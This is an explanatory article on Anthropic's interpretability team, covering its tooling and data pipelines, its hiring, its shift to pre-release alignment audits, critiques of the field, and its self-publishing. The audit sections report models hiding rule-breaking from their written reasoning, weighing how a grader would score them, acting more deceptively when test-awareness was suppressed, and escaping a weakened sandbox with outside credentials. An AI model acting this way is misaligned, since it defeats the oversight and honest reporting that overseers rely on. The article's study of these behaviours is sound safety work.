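The probes run on the server, which avoids moving a lot of data. To find the words that activate a neuron most strongly, a researcher may run millions of texts through the model. A probe can keep a running list of the top ten words for each neuron and send back only that list. Elhage and colleagues estimate that sending back every activation would make the job orders of magnitude slower.

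Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems for running large models. By December 2021 the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work. It was useful even for small models, because researchers could connect to a running server instead of waiting for the model to load.

Researchers elsewhere had the same problem but lacked a company's computers. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2024) presented a system in which a researcher writes an experiment with a free program called NNsight and sends it to NDIF, a service that runs it on GPUs shared with other users.

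The team's other early tool, *PySvelte*, was for making interactive diagrams. Machine-learning researchers work almost entirely in the programming language Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics are made for the web. With PySvelte, a colleague who knew web programming could build a diagram once, and everyone else could display it with one line of Python and publish it as a web page to share. Anthropic released the library as an unsupported example and froze the public copy in December 2021.

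Anthropic has treated at least one later tool the same way. It released *headvis*, which displays what attention heads do, as reference code that it doesn't maintain. Outsiders can learn from such releases but can't count on anyone to fix them.

### From one GPU to tens of millions of features

Sparse autoencoders made the engineering much harder. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the team went from extracting features from a one-layer model to extracting tens of millions of them from Claude 3 Sonnet, which is several orders of magnitude larger.

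An autoencoder for a commercial model no longer fitted on one GPU, so the team had to divide its parameters among several GPUs and keep them working together. This was harder than the mathematics, which hardly had to change. A blogger called Strad, whose Effective Altruism Forum post summarised the team's roundtable video, reported that the researchers found the autoencoder relatively simple and well suited to larger models.

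The computation required also grew quickly. In the April 2024 Circuits Update, Lindsey, Tom Conerly and three colleagues explained that it is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples the computation. They recommended measuring how results improve across many small runs and using the trend to choose settings for the large ones.

Large autoencoders also failed in ways that extra computing power couldn't fix. With the team's 2023 training method, runs with very many features often produced many "dead" ones, which never became active, or many near-copies of the same feature. Conerly and four colleagues reported a better method in the same update. It worked with several million features, and fewer than 1% were dead at the end of training.

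They thought the most important change was to the penalty for using many features at once. The old method fixed the length of every feature's direction at one and penalised only the feature's strength. The new method lets the lengths vary and penalises strength multiplied by length. If it penalised strength alone, the autoencoder could make a direction ten times longer and its strength ten times smaller, and rebuild the same activation with a tenth of the penalty.

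### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Before the team can train an autoencoder, it has to collect activations from the model and shuffle them. The model produces them in the order of the text, so a long computer program followed by a cookbook would give thousands of activations from code and then thousands from recipes. Without shuffling, the autoencoder could learn patterns that exist only because of that order.

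*How to shuffle a big dataset*, a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street that the team later drew on, gives an extreme example. A network trained on 50,000 pictures of cats and then 50,000 of dogs first learns that everything is a cat, then that everything is a dog. It loses most of the finer distinctions it picked up along the way.

At first the team's data fitted on one GPU and was trivial to shuffle. When the data outgrew that, the team chose a method it could implement quickly instead of building a system that could handle petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

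The quick method generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among many jobs, which are programs that run at the same time. With 100 jobs, for example, each job wrote one hundredth of the shuffled data. The points in that hundredth were scattered all over the original data, so every job had to read the entire dataset to find them.

Adding more jobs couldn't solve this, because each new job also had to read the whole dataset. By the October 2023 report, the team had 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. At an assumed reading speed of one gigabyte per second, a job would need almost 28 hours to read the data once. The team's shuffles went from taking hours to taking days.

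The replacement works in several passes, and in each pass every job reads only its own part of the data. Anthropic gave the example of jobs that can each hold 100 GB in memory and write 100 files of 1 GB. Applied to the team's 100 TB, the method would go like this:

1. In the first pass, 1,000 jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it in memory and divide it among 100 numbered files.
2. The first file from every job goes into one group, the second file from every job into another, and so on. This makes 100 groups of 1 TB. The first group contains the points for the first hundredth of the final order, but they aren't yet in random order within it.
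3. One terabyte is still too much for one job's memory, so each group goes through a second pass. Ten jobs read 100 GB each, shuffle it and again write 100 files. Collecting the files by number now gives groups of only 10 GB.
4. In the third pass, a job loads each 10 GB group into memory, shuffles it and writes it out in its final order.

Together, the jobs read the 100 TB three times, or 300 TB in total. With the old method, 1,000 jobs would have read 100,000 TB between them.

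Each extra pass makes it possible to shuffle 100 times as much data. With *p* passes, the limit is 100 GB × 100^(*p* − 1):

| Passes | Largest dataset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 GB |
| 2 | 10 TB |
| 3 | 1 PB |
| 4 | 100 PB |

The final shuffle in memory counts as a pass, so data that fits in memory from the start needs one pass.

Jane Street uses two passes and sends each point to a random pile, which makes every final order equally likely. Anthropic's equal-sized files make the result slightly too even, because each job contributes exactly 1 GB to every group, whereas in a perfectly random order the amounts would vary. This should make no practical difference to an autoencoder, since the shuffle only has to break up long runs of similar text.

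The new shuffle was quick and reliable enough that the team stopped thinking about it. Anthropic didn't claim to have invented the method, and it said that better and faster versions certainly existed.

### Finding examples for millions of features

To label a feature, a researcher needs pieces of text that activate it. The team collects examples at several levels of activation, not just the strongest, because a feature may respond weakly to text quite different from the text that activates it most.

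The team checks its features against a dataset of 100 million tokens. With ten million features, there would be a quadrillion combinations of feature and token to check. The team originally did this in a single job, but it soon had too many features for that.

The current system splits both the tokens and the features into slices, and each job checks one slice of the features against one slice of the tokens. If there are 100 slices of each, that makes 10,000 jobs. For each feature, a job keeps a fixed number of the tokens that activate it most, and ten times as many chosen at random from all those that activate it. The jobs don't need to run Claude again, because the team has already stored the activations.

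A second round of jobs divides the work by feature only. If the first round kept the top 20 tokens from each slice, a job in the second round combines 100 lists for each feature and picks the top 20 of the 2,000 tokens. This gives the correct answer for the whole dataset, because a token in the overall top 20 must also be in the top 20 of its slice.

A single token is rarely informative, though. If a feature responds to "bank", a researcher needs the surrounding words to know whether it concerns money or rivers. The system therefore also has to calculate how strongly the feature responds to the neighbouring tokens. The team's first attempt at this was slow because each job loaded the stored activations for the examples of a group of features, and those examples were scattered at random through the dataset, with no easy way to read only the parts the job needed.

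Reading a large dataset in random order can be extremely slow. Jane Street found that reading 220 million compressed examples one at a time in random order would have taken 2.75 years, while its two-pass shuffle took about a day. The gap was smaller with uncompressed data on fast local drives, but reading in order was still 48 times faster.

The team fixed its pipeline by adding a round of jobs that divide the work by dataset. Each job goes through one slice of the stored activations in order and copies what each group of features will need into a separate file. In the last round, each job reads the files for one group of features, calculates the features' responses to the surrounding tokens and writes the results in a format the team's website can display.

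Even a perfect pipeline can only find examples that are in its dataset. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Lindsey warned in a Circuits Update that some of the examples published with the team's March 2025 report were misleading. The examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow, which made a few features look specific to making bombs. When the researchers tried other texts, a username containing "bombayrocks" activated one of these features 15% more strongly than the strongest published example. The team had used a different, internal dataset for its own labels, but an outside reader could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

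### Was engineering really the bottleneck?

Anthropic had an incentive to emphasise engineering because it was trying to recruit engineers. It made an even stronger claim in its April 2024 job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. The company believed that superposition, the main obstacle to understanding language models, had gone "from an open research question to primarily an engineering challenge".

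That was too optimistic. A year later, Chen and Lindsey used an attribution graph to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request that spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters. The graph helped them discover that the odd spelling made the model more likely to refuse. It even refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb. But the graph couldn't explain why, because tracing the refusal backwards mostly led to "error nodes", which stand for activity that the features don't capture.

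The team had 30 million features for these graphs. More features might have closed the gap, but the method may also miss some things no matter how many it uses. Engineering was a bottleneck because the team couldn't have studied Claude this way without the engineering work, but important research questions also remained open.

This uncertainty also affects how much the team builds. Many research ideas fail, so the team normally doesn't put much effort into infrastructure for an idea until the idea shows promise, according to Anthropic. For example, the team didn't know at first whether autoencoders would work, and it put more work into infrastructure for them as successful experiments made it more confident.

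It makes sense to build a rough pipeline for each idea first, and a scalable one only for ideas that succeed. As an invented example, suppose a rough pipeline takes one week to build, a scalable one takes four, and one idea in five succeeds. Building rough pipelines for five ideas and a scalable one for the idea that succeeds takes nine weeks, while building scalable pipelines for all five takes 20.

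The drawback is that successful ideas run on poor infrastructure for a while, as the autoencoders did when shuffling took days. The team has to notice when a quick solution takes more work than a proper one would. According to Strad, the researchers in the roundtable stressed the ability to tell code they would use once from code they would depend on for a long time.

### Scientists, engineers and infrastructure engineers

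The team's two main technical jobs, research scientist and research engineer, have always overlapped. In April 2024, Anthropic gave the research engineer four duties: building infrastructure for experiments, designing and running them, developing methods for understanding models, and communicating the results. Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement for a research scientist lists the same four word for word and adds a fifth, creating and analysing new features and circuits.

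By then the engineer's job had become more distinct. In the June 2025 version of Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the engineer still ran and analysed experiments, but also had to make research run efficiently at large scale, build tools for faster experiments, and help other teams use interpretability to make models safer. Anthropic kept the same list of duties in January 2026. The sample projects included building Garcon and shuffling petabytes of activations.

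In August 2026 Anthropic advertised a more specialised job, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The engineer would be an early member of a new infrastructure group within the team and would help decide what the group should do.

| | Research scientist, March 2026 | Research engineer, January 2026 | Infrastructure software engineer, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | New methods, features and circuits; experiments | Experiments at scale; research tools | Secure access to models; storage; scheduling |
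| Experience wanted | A strong research record in any field and some interpretability work | At least 5 years of building software and some AI research | Significant experience with secure, scalable systems; no research needed |
| Advertised salary | $350,000–$850,000 | $315,000–$560,000 | $320,000–$485,000 |

Security is a large part of the new job because interpretability researchers need unusually deep access to Anthropic's models. Most people can study Claude only by sending it text and reading its answers, but the team's researchers need to read and change what happens inside the model, and sometimes to experiment directly on the weights. Anthropic has good reason to restrict access to the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. But research becomes very slow if every new experiment needs a special security exception.

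Anthropic wanted the infrastructure engineer to create a protected environment where researchers could work on the weights of its most advanced models without negotiating access each time. The engineer would also manage petabytes of research data, decide what to keep and for how long, and build tools for sharing out computing time. Other duties included protecting private data, improving the tools for AI coding agents, and turning research code into dependable systems for auditing models.

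This is compatible with the policy of waiting until an idea works. A pipeline for displaying autoencoder features is wasted work if autoencoders fail, but researchers need secure access, storage and computing time whichever method they use.

Anthropic's attitude to engineering and research has changed little, although its job advertisements suggest otherwise. In April 2024, it told applicants for the team's manager post that it had no boundaries between the two and expected all technical staff to contribute to both as needed. It left that statement out of the infrastructure advertisement in August 2026.

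The sentence came from a standard passage about the whole company, which also appeared in the April 2024 advertisement for a research engineer. Anthropic had removed it from the research engineer advertisement by June 2025, more than a year before advertising the infrastructure job. It is also missing from the March 2026 advertisement for a research scientist, though Anthropic still asked for people who see research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin". The company said that every member of the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets results.

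The company as a whole expressed the same view in July 2025, when its careers page, *Join the team*, said that engineers do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering. As evidence, it said that all Anthropic's papers had engineers as authors, often as first author, and that both groups shared the title "Member of Technical Staff".

The listed duties are better evidence of a change than the missing sentence. In April 2024, one research engineer might have made the computing cluster more reliable, improved the team's programming tools and designed scientific experiments. By August 2026, Anthropic wanted someone to focus on the cluster and the tools. Infrastructure engineers would sit with researchers and learn about their work, but their listed responsibilities didn't include running experiments. So the roles of research scientist and research engineer still overlap, but some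 infrastructure work has become a separate specialism.

Advertised pay differs too, despite the shared title. The highest advertised salary for a research scientist is about 50% above that for a research engineer and 75% above that for an infrastructure engineer. The ranges overlap a great deal, though, and don't show what people in these jobs earn.

### How newcomers learn the field

Few people arrive with both the engineering and the research skills the job requires. Sam Zimmerman wrote a guide for newcomers in Anthropic's April 2025 Circuits Update, with separate advice for engineers and researchers.

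Engineers usually need to learn the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to basic science. The adjustment can be difficult because a researcher studying a strange feature may not know whether there is anything to find, whereas an engineer fixing a slow shuffle knows what success looks like. Zimmerman warned that many of the field's most important questions had no clear answers yet, and said the team wanted people who found this exciting.

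Academic researchers, by contrast, often have little experience of large, complicated codebases, or of fast research in which a whole team depends on the same code. Zimmerman advised them to learn Python thoroughly, write clean code that runs reasonably fast, and contribute to established open-source projects. Researchers could start by fixing a bug or adding a test, and more experienced programmers would review their work. Many projects label suitable tasks as a "good first issue".

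Anthropic also adapts its interviews to this divide. It found that most applicants were clearly stronger on one side, so in July 2025 it advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. It said they would do much better in those interviews and, once hired, would have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else. About half of its technical staff had a doctorate, and about half had worked in machine learning before.

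The interpretability team has raised its requirements for research engineers. In April 2024 it asked for significant software experience and a wish to learn about interpretability. By June 2025 it wanted five to ten years or more of experience building software and some experience of AI research. Anthropic redirects research scientist applicants who have no publications or other research outputs to the engineering job.

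Newcomers therefore need some research experience before the team will hire them as researchers. Anthropic gives weight to independent projects, good blog posts and substantial open-source work, so they don't necessarily need a university post. They can also practise on small open models. When Anthropic released tools for drawing attribution graphs, it demonstrated them on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and invited others to look for circuits that its own researchers hadn't yet analysed.

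## How did the team move from basic research towards checking models before release?

Anthropic's interpretability team began by trying to understand neural networks in general, and by 2026 it was also helping to check new Claude models before release. By June 2024 the team was planning its research around the company's safety policy. In 2025 it tried out its tools on models with planted flaws. By April 2026 its methods were a substantial part of Anthropic's system cards, the public safety reports on new models.

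### Foundations first

Between December 2021 and the end of 2023, the team published 16 items on the Thread (according to the dated list in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*), none of which was about checking a commercial model for safety.

The research was still aimed at safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described its "north star" as supporting claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing can't establish such a claim, because it measures average behaviour on a sample of inputs, which may not include the dangerous ones. Olah hoped that researchers could work through a complete set of the model's features and so, in some sense, cover all of its behaviour. He called the idea vague and highly speculative. The team would first have to solve superposition, and then make its methods work on very large models.

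Olah didn't want to plan the research backwards from safety goals. He thought researchers in such a young field would learn more by following their curiosity, and even their sense of beauty, until they understood it better.

He also thought that people who start from the big questions can easily fool themselves. For example, a researcher who expects a vision network to contain a dog-head detector might train a simple classifier to look for one in one layer. The classifier may succeed even if the layer has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head well. The researcher would then report a detector that isn't there. Starting with small parts is slower, but it lets researchers check each claim.

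By June 2024 the team was thinking about its roadmap in terms of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to reach certain safety milestones before it developed or deployed models above matching levels of capability. Anthropic said that when the team chose projects, it considered the state of the field, the problems it could address, and how its work could affect those milestones. Day-to-day research was still "very exploratory".

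The subjects on the Thread began to change too. In October 2024 the team compared ways of using a model's internal activity to detect harmful text, and in April 2025 it wrote about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

### The goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company was "doubling down" on the subject, with the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

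Amodei's longer-term aim was a "brain scan" for new models that would be very likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that make jailbreaks possible. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. He expected these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

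He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this stage within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal was more urgent, presumably because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the team had found at most 3% of them. He also acknowledged that a full list of features and circuits wouldn't reduce any risk until someone worked out how to use it.

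Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most", so progress towards the goal is hard to judge. Anthropic had already begun planting known problems in models and counting how many of them researchers found, which is one fairly objective way to measure progress.

### Looking for a hidden goal

In the exercise that Amodei described, a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several blue teams tried to identify it. Four blue teams took part, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three discovered its hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

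The study is better evidence for the value of access to a model and its training data than for interpretability. The three successful teams could look inside the model, but they could also search its training data for clues. Amodei reported that some teams had used interpretability tools productively, but the United Nations University noted in its summary of the study that searching the data by meaning sometimes gave similar results. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect bad luck.

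Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 the interpretability and Alignment Science teams therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used these tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

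A single agent discovered the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They concluded that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to finding the goal. But they had used this game to develop the agent, so its score may overstate its ability. Planted goals may also differ from the problems that arise in real models.

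Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Interpretability has to compete with methods like this one, although the two agents' scores aren't comparable because their tasks were different.

Later tests were less encouraging. Researchers had no standard way to tell which auditing tools were worth using, so Anthropic released *AuditBench* (2026), a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent tries to identify each model's behaviour using different combinations of tools. The most effective tools overall used a second model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, and did not examine that model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. Sometimes the agent failed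 to reach the right hypothesis even when a tool gave it accurate evidence.

### Interpretability in the system cards

Anthropic also used the new methods on models it planned to release. Before launching Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it carried out an alignment audit, a systematic search for problems such as flattery and hidden goals. The investigator agent found some notable behaviour in real models, but the agent findings in Anthropic's published Claude 4 assessment came mainly from the agent that held conversations.

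Interpretability had a larger role in Anthropic's April 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page in an independent online guide to the card. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to a given action. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

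The most important finding was that monitoring only the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a task, would have missed some warning signs. When Mythos Preview broke rules, features for rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active even if the written reasoning gave no hint of them, as the guide's *Section 4a* explains. Occasionally the model also considered how an automated grader would score its work without writing this down.

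These readings made some incidents look more serious, because they were evidence against the model being merely confused. They don't seem to have changed Anthropic's overall conclusion, which was that it had found no coherent misaligned goals but thought some risk remained. Anthropic also had a lot of other evidence, including a behavioural audit of 2,300 sessions that showed improvement on nearly every safety measure, according to the guide's *Overview*.

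Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it made Mythos Preview available in its internal agentic tools. The team involved included interpretability researchers.

Later that month, Anthropic used a different method for the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. Models can often recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during it less reassuring. Researchers therefore suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and checked whether its behaviour changed. Deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in any earlier generation of Claude.

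Some of the model's honesty in ordinary tests therefore probably depended on recognising that it was being tested, though suppressing one pattern can also disturb other processing. The experiment gave readers a reason to trust the ordinary test scores less. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model anyway.

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026). The reason it gave, recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, was unrelated to interpretability. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026).

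The latest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic launched on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

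For example, Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this drop could be because the model suspected it was being tested. Interpretability is most useful for questions like this, which behaviour alone can't settle. Anthropic used it alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, and rated the risk as low.

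It is hard to tell how much interpretability affected that rating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that Anthropic's marginal judgements about its risk categories still come down to "vibes". Without a stated rule for combining the evidence, outsiders can't work out what findings about a model's internals would change the rating.

### Deadlines and a new job description

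The team publishes in system cards as well as on the Thread. Researchers can delay a Thread report if they don't understand a result, but a system card has to be ready around the time of the model's launch. In March 2026, Anthropic told applicants for an engineering job that the team now did safety audits "with real deadlines and high reliability expectations".

A deadline can force the team to publish before it has finished investigating. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't explain some of its findings. It also asked Mythos Preview to review the alignment assessment, and the model's published comment mentioned time pressure.

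Anthropic has changed how it describes the team's purpose. In its March advertisement, it said the team was reverse-engineering trained models because a mechanistic understanding is "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". Anthropic left that claim out of its August advertisement for an engineer to join the new infrastructure group. It said instead that the team works to understand what happens inside models and "applies our best techniques to keep frontier AI safe as it rapidly improves". It also told applicants that their work would set the pace at which interpretability results "reach real safety decisions".

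The new wording alone would be weak evidence of a new mission, because the advertisements were for different jobs and Anthropic still compared the work to reverse-engineering binary programs in both. But in his December 2026 post on the team's priorities, Lindsey also treated the effort to understand networks completely as the team's historical agenda.

The team has continued basic research alongside the audits. It published a study of the geometry behind a counting task in October 2025 and the global workspace paper in July 2026.

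### Has mechanistic work been useful?

Some researchers think the whole approach was a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied to Amodei's essay within weeks, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" despite more than a decade of work.

Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argued that advanced models are too complex for a person to understand in full detail. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while a person can grasp an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They thought AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule.

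They also listed methods that had disappointed. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning in one dataset responded to quite different sentences in another. Anthropic's team had a similar problem with its "bomb" features. Google DeepMind had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

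Some of the examples aren't relevant to Anthropic's work. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, but they don't reverse-engineer the computation behind it.

The complexity argument works well against the hope of explaining a whole model, which Olah's "north star" would probably require. It is less convincing against a narrow audit, because researchers don't have to explain everything else a model can do to find out whether it represented concealment while it broke a rule.

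Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks had worked on this method, so he had a stake in the argument. But Anthropic's research has since moved closer to it, as in the emotion study of April 2026. Olah's dog-head example is still a reason for caution, because a pattern that predicts honesty may not be one the model uses. Researchers can partly check this by changing the pattern and measuring what the model then does.

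The strongest evidence for the sceptics came from Anthropic itself in August 2026. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system looks for surprising behaviour, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs in 30 new responses. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because of the names of some parameters. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

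The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 each original transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also consult one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of these versions predicted better than the one that had only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

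The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, the natural language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

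Anthropic often uses the same kinds of tools for its system cards. Karvonen and colleagues discussed a recent card's claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. Readers will find this reassuring only if they assume that the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and a reading of its activations is limited evidence for that. The researchers recommended treating such causal claims as only suggestive. They added that most case studies in the cards lack a comparison with what someone could have learned from the transcript alone.

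They still considered the tools valuable. Their test covered mostly simple behaviour, while the cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. The tools also provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. The criticism applies less to the Opus 4.7 experiment, in which Anthropic's researchers changed the model's internal activity and observed the effect.

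The returns by late 2026 were therefore better than "roughly nonexistent". Interpretability has given auditors useful leads and a way to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. But Amodei's goal was to detect most problems reliably, and in the two broadest tests of 2026 the tools added little or nothing to cheaper methods. Anthropic would need rapid progress to meet that goal by 2027. A transcript-only comparison in each system card would make its progress easier to judge.

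## Why does the team publish on its own website?

The team wants to publish interactive articles, and Distill, the journal that specialised in them, went on hiatus in July 2021. The team gave this reason on the Thread's front page, as it stood in March 2024, where it said that interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles and that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill. Instead it followed the example of David Ha, an AI researcher who builds websites for his research projects, as he did for his paper *World Models*.

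Olah was himself one of the four people who drafted the hiatus announcement, in which they argued that most researchers would do better to publish their own work. He followed that advice when the Thread opened less than six months later.

Interactive pages let readers check the team's feature labels against far more examples than a printed paper has room for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million features. They showed some of the strongest examples for the features they discussed, and readers could click on a feature's number to see a larger random sample.

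### What Distill was for

Distill launched in March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research. Its editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs. They thought that universities and employers didn't count explanations, visualisations and interactive articles as real scientific publications, which discouraged people from making them. If a peer-reviewed journal published such work, authors would get ordinary academic credit and more people would produce it.

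Writing for Distill was different from writing for a machine-learning conference. Sam Greydanus, who published an article in Distill, described the difference in his blog post *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. He imagines explaining his results to one of his professors when he writes a conference paper, but for Distill he imagined a smart undergraduate. He also found it hard at that time to publish a deep-learning paper without a table showing that its method beat all the others. Distill's authors could instead study a model as a naturalist would, by collecting observations, analysing them and reporting what they found.

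That suited interpretability, because a description of what a neuron does has no score to put in such a table. But publishing in the journal was slow. Greydanus advised authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, for both writing and review. He had to delete his own draft and start again a couple of times, though he still recommended the journal.

In *Distill Update 2018*, Distill's editors (2018) reported that the journal had more than a million readers and that its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each. That average would have placed Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers if you publish very few.

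The editors were already overworked, though. They sometimes spent 20 to 80 hours helping authors with a single article, and some authors still got a slow and indecisive review. They had also received 59 submissions for a prize and hadn't managed to award it. They planned to make the review process more formal and recruit more editors.

### Why the editors stopped

Three years later, Distill's editors announced in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that the journal would take a one-year break, and warned that they might extend it indefinitely. The journal hasn't resumed regular publication.

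Distill's editors no longer believed that a journal could win academic credit for unusual work. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones didn't, even when it appeared in Distill. They gave no data for this impression, and it leaves out institutions in between, such as a university department that likes an interactive article but needs evidence of peer review to count it towards a promotion.

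They had also been wrong to think that so few people wrote these articles because authors had nowhere to publish them. The main obstacles were the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. A journal can't do much about either unless its editors do some of the work themselves.

Distill's editors gave some early articles more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, writing and structure, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. An editor who has spent a week improving someone's diagrams wants the article to succeed, but still has to be willing to reject it. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but would have made it impossible for the editor to judge the article independently. The help also tended to come too late, because authors had usually settled an article's basic design before submitting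 it.

Few people wrote in this style, so a fair number of Distill's articles came from its own editors. Some critics saw this as a kind of corruption, even though another editor made the decision in such cases. As a result, Distill avoided publishing several editors' articles that the team thought were valuable. The editors concluded that if a structure makes a public good look corrupt, the structure is probably flawed. That conclusion is a little convenient for them, since what looks like a conflict of interest is sometimes a real one.

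By 2021 several of the volunteers had burned out. Reviews had slowed until Distill was much like any other journal, and the editors weren't sure that their reviews were still worth the authors' time. They also worried that a half-heartedly run Distill might discourage other people from starting something better. They considered handing the journal to a new team but wanted to preserve its original character.

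### The case for self-publication

The editors expected self-publication to replace journals for most papers. In many areas of physics, researchers already published mainly by posting papers on arXiv, a free online repository. Self-publishing lets researchers release work quickly, on any subject and in any format.

The editors also thought self-publication gave people better incentives. In journal review, the authors care most about the result but have little control over the process, while the reviewers are often overworked and have no particular reason to hurry. Many authors also ask colleagues for comments before submitting. The editors thought these informal reviews were often faster and more useful, because the authors organise them and the reviewers are trying to help someone they know and don't have to decide whether to accept the paper.

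People who know the authors are more likely to share their assumptions. A friendly colleague will probably spot a mistake in an experiment, but may not ask whether superposition was the right theory.

The editors conceded that peer review run by journals has benefits. It can stop false or irreproducible results and saves readers time by filtering out weak papers. Junior researchers get comments they might not get elsewhere, and research groups at different institutions have to address each other's criticism. Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, may also be fairer.

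But the editors doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits. For every paper on a subject like COVID, where errors could harm the public, there are thousands that only a handful of specialists will read, and journals ask those same specialists to review them. When Distill published discussions of important papers, the editors found that reviewers were willing to put in orders of magnitude more effort than usual. They therefore suspected that it would be better to concentrate on reviewing controversial or important papers.

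By that standard, some of the team's work now needs more outside scrutiny than it did in 2021. The first report was about toy models, and few people outside the field had reason to care whether it was right. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) claims that some Claude models have a limited awareness of their own internal states, perhaps the most controversial subject in the field. In one experiment, he added the pattern for a concept such as "all caps" to the models' activations, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. He stressed that the ability is highly unreliable and that the study doesn't address whether the models have subjective experience.

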